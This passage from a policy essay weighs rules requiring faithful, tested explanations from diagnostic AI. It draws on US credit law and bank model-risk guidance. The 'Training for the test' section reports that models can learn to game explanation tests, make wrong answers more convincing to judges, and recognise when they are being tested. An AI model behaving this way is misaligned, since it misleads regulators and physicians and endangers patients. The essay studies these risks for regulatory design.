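The company would have to use emergency records to test the version on sale. It would pay for the test and probably recover the money through its prices. Without a pass mark, though, it could publish a score of 30% and carry on selling. It could also rename the reasons "relevant findings" and argue that they aren't explanations. The law could prevent this by defining an explanation as anything a reasonable user would take for one. A physician who reads "Suspected clot. Relevant findings: fast pulse, low oxygen" will assume that those findings led to the diagnosis.

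This rule would also apply to a program that suggests billing codes and gives a short reason for each. A narrower duty would leave such products alone:

> If a safety case relies on explanations to reduce a risk, the maker must show through tests of that model version in that context of use that the explanations reduce the risk.

If the assistant's safety case claims that the reasons help physicians catch wrong diagnoses, the company needs evidence for the claim. It could avoid gathering that evidence by deleting the claim but still showing the reasons, and physicians would rely on them as much as before. The rule should therefore also cover risks that explanations create. Companies would spend less on testing under this rule, but the regulator would spend more, because someone has to read each safety case closely enough to notice a missing claim.

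A regulator who wanted certainty could write the test and the pass mark into the rule:

> In the Annex A test, the explanations of a diagnostic AI system must disclose at least 75% of the planted guesses that change its diagnosis.

If the requirement specified the test, every company would know what it had to achieve, and hospitals could compare products. But the assistant's maker could end every explanation with a list of every colleague's comment in the record. The list would mention nearly every guess the testers had planted without showing the physician which one had changed the diagnosis. The maker's costs would be predictable, and the regulator would pay to maintain the test. If the test was a poor one, patients would be harmed by explanations that passed it and still misled their doctors.

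The heaviest rule would require every system to explain itself:

> A maker may not supply a diagnostic AI system unless the system explains every diagnosis and the maker has shown that the explanations are faithful for that model version and context of use.

The assistant's maker could no longer avoid the rule by removing the reasons, and an alarm for dangerous heart rhythms would need explanations too. But a maker could comply with true but nearly empty statements, such as "This diagnosis is based on the patient's history and vital signs." This statement would pass a removal test, since deleting the history and vital signs would change almost any diagnosis. Other makers might switch to a simpler, less accurate model, which would miss more diagnoses.

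For a product like the assistant, requiring tests whenever explanations appear seems the best starting point, because the maker must either produce evidence or change what physicians see. The requirement still needs a pass mark for dangerous uses.

### What American lenders have to explain

American credit law requires accurate explanations but doesn't require anyone to test them. Since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The reasons must be accurate and include every principal one, so the law in effect requires faithful explanations, though it doesn't use that term.

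Shanklin and colleagues explain that the notices are meant to discourage discrimination, because a lender that has to give its real reasons can't substitute innocent ones, and to help applicants correct errors or improve their finances. But lenders may choose how to select the reasons, and some methods help applicants less than others.

Shanklin and colleagues give an example using the method that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed. A model adds 4 points to an applicant's risk score when a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit occur together, and nothing when only one of them is present. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The method splits the joint effect equally:

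| Factor | Points the method assigns | Fall in the score if the applicant fixes only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and recent applications, though fixing either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

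Ranking factors by the last column doesn't work for every model. If a model adds a penalty when *either* of two factors is bad, an applicant with both problems gains nothing by fixing one, so the ranking would leave out both. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender has to justify its method by the purpose of the notice.

A medical rule that required only "accurate reasons" would have the same gap. The rule should also state what a reader may conclude from a reason, for example that the diagnosis could change if the cited finding were wrong, so that a tester could check that claim.

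### What bank regulators expect

Banking regulators take nearly the opposite approach, expecting banks to test their models but treating explanations as optional. On 17 April 2026, three American agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends that banks examine a model's design and compare its outputs with real outcomes, generally before first use. It lists "interpretability measures" only as one option for assessing the design, alongside comparison with other models.

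The guidance isn't enforceable. A bank won't face criticism just for departing from it, although the agencies can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative AI, so it wouldn't cover a language model like the assistant's.

The previous guidance went further on explanations. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Under that handbook, if a model's design was hard to evaluate, someone had to determine whether the model was explainable enough for its use. The OCC withdrew the handbook's booklet on model risk on the day the new guidance appeared, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

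In November, the agency issued a separate framework, announced in the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), to help its examiners assess generative AI and AI agents. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI. Explainability is one of nine factors a bank could consider when classifying the risk of a use, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework covers credit decisions but sets no enforceable standards, and banks' other legal duties still apply. A bank that uses a language model to refuse loans must therefore still give applicants accurate reasons, but neither document requires it to test whether the model's reasons are accurate.

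*Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, an international body that supports financial supervisors, shows that the gap also exists outside the United States. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that explanations can be unfaithful or unstable, and that the field has no universally accepted measure of whether they are correct. They mainly propose using several explanation methods, setting higher standards for riskier uses and adding safeguards such as human oversight, but they don't propose a test of faithfulness.

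They also describe a 2025 paper from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which suggests that an insurer could make the use of a complex model conditional on tools such as SHAP or LIME, while recognising their limitations. An insurer could meet that condition by installing SHAP and displaying its scores, without learning whether the scores described the model.

### Defining the domain and the version

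A maker could defeat any of the five rules by defining "context of use" or "model version" too broadly. If the context were "medicine", one test on exam questions would cover every medical product. But a definition as narrow as "adults with chest pain on night shifts at one hospital" would require more tests than anyone could afford.

The law could let the company declare the context of use and require the test to cover all of it. If the company declared "adults in emergency departments", it would have to report separate results for each major medical complaint and user group. A narrower declaration would limit sales but make the test cheaper, which gives the company a reason not to claim too much.

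The hospital would then have to keep its use within the declared context, which it could check with the query logs that Konrad and colleagues propose. If 8% of the patients it used the assistant for were children and the company had tested only on adult cases, the hospital would have to block the children's cases or obtain another test. The bank agencies are less strict, suggesting that a bank consider further analysis when it extends a model beyond its original use.

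Versions are harder to define. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that some financial rules prescribe a process for changing a model, although it is unclear what counts as a change to an AI model. There are at least three possible definitions:

- **The same name.** This is simple, but a supplier can alter a model without renaming it.
- **The same files.** This is exact, but a model that retrains every night would have 365 versions a year. A company that uses a model on its supplier's servers can't inspect the files either.
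- **The same behaviour on a fixed set of cases.** This is closest to what matters to patients, provided that the comparison includes the explanations as well as the diagnoses.

A workable rule could count any change to the model's weights, instructions, search tool, explanation method or display as a new version, but let the maker keep using the old results if the new version passed a bridging test. A change control plan could list exempt edits. For a model that retrains every night, the plan could cover the retraining procedure instead of each night's result.

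This puts the burden of proof on the maker, which usually knows more about the change than anyone else. Under the OCC's framework, a bank may reassess a use after a "material change". In a medical rule, that phrase alone might let a company decide a change was immaterial without testing it.

### How strict to be

The OCC (2026) suggests basing controls on the consequences of a failure instead of how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. A medical rule could apply the same principle:

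| Use | Duty |
|---|---|
| Drafts a letter that a clinician will check | Disclose whether anyone has tested the explanations |
| Suggests a diagnosis at a routine appointment | Test the explanations and publish the results |
| Suggests a diagnosis in an emergency | Also meet a pass mark set in advance, with an outside laboratory repeating the test |

Many financial regulators count complexity as a risk too. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note the irony that explainability then matters most for the models that are least explainable. They suggest waivers for complex models that fall slightly short of the standard but clearly outperform simpler ones. A bank with a waiver might have to test the model's stability often, including through third parties, and install automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme conditions.

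A universal duty to explain would need waivers of this kind, or hospitals could lose their most accurate systems. A duty that applies only to products that show explanations wouldn't need waivers, because a company with an accurate model and poor explanations can sell the model without the explanations.

### Metrics in law or in standards

A statute that names a metric might soon be out of date, because measures such as the cue test can become less informative as models change. A technical standard is easier to revise, so it is a better place for the test method, the grader's instructions and the pass mark.

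The duty itself belongs in binding law. In 2022, the American consumer finance regulator issued a circular confirming that lenders who use complex algorithms still have to give accurate reasons. It withdrew the circular in 2025, and in April 2026 it removed another part of its credit discrimination rules. The duty to give reasons survived both changes because it rests on a statute and a regulation. The OCC's expectation about explainability was only in a handbook, so the agency could withdraw it with a bulletin.

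One weakness of standards is that companies may help write the tests they will have to pass. The law could reduce this risk by requiring the standards body to include clinicians and independent testers and to review the tests every two years.

### Removing the explanations

Removing the explanations is the cheapest way to comply with most of these rules. Doing so makes patients safer if the explanations lead physicians to accept more wrong diagnoses.

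But a company might also remove good explanations because testing them costs more than they bring in. Physicians who wanted reasons might then paste the case into a general chatbot, whose explanations nobody has tested for that use. A regulator could lower the cost of the test, or allow a limited release in which clinicians review the explanations while the company collects evidence. The bank agencies accept something similar when a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, as long as the bank considers limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

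The testing requirement should also apply only to explanations that users see. Engineers could still use untested explanations to look for faults, and the company could label the hidden explanations as untested and store them for investigators.

### Training for the test

Once a metric decides whether a product can be sold, companies will train models to score well on it. Konrad and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback could make wrong answers to complex questions more convincing to the people judging them. A rule that relied on experts' ratings of explanations could have the same effect. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani showing that people can deliberately produce misleading explanations of a black box.

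The rule has still worked if the company trains the assistant to disclose colleagues' guesses for the test and it then discloses them for real patients. A tester can check this by using a kind of cue that the company didn't expect. If the assistant discloses 95% of guesses planted in triage notes but only 50% of those planted in ambulance reports, it has probably learned to handle triage notes rather than to disclose what influenced it.

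Konrad and colleagues recommend publishing the grading criteria and the types of failure while keeping sensitive test cases secret. Secrecy may not be enough, because a model may still recognize that it is being tested. In a study they cite, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at distinguishing test transcripts from transcripts of real use, where guessing would score 0.5 and people scored 0.92. For high-risk products, the rule should therefore also require results from unedited patient records.

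### Favouring large firms

Testing costs about the same however many customers a company has. If a full test costs $148,000 in clinicians' time, a company that serves 500 hospitals pays $296 per hospital, and one that serves ten pays $14,800. Small companies may also depend on a model they can't inspect. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 British survey in which half of the responding financial firms only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

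The central bank of the United Arab Emirates requires firms to treat a third-party model that they don't fully understand as unfit for purpose, while Japan's regulator accepts that validation of such a model may have to use the best available information. The Emirati approach would probably exclude most small medical companies that build on a large language model. It would also be stricter than necessary here, because a cue test needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

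Konrad and colleagues would place the duties on the integrator, the company that puts a model to a particular use. That makes sense for the test itself, since the supplier doesn't know how every customer will use the model. But a small integrator may lack the bargaining power to get notice of changes or access to old versions, so the law should require suppliers to provide both.

Sharing the cost of testing would be better than exempting small firms, though an exemption would be simpler. The bank agencies expect their guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, with an exception for smaller banks that have significant exposure to model risk. In medicine, however, a company's size is a poor guide to danger, because a misleading explanation from a small company can harm a patient just as badly as one from a large company. To share the cost, a public body could maintain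 confidential sets of patient records and pay accredited laboratories to run the standard tests, charging each company according to its sales.
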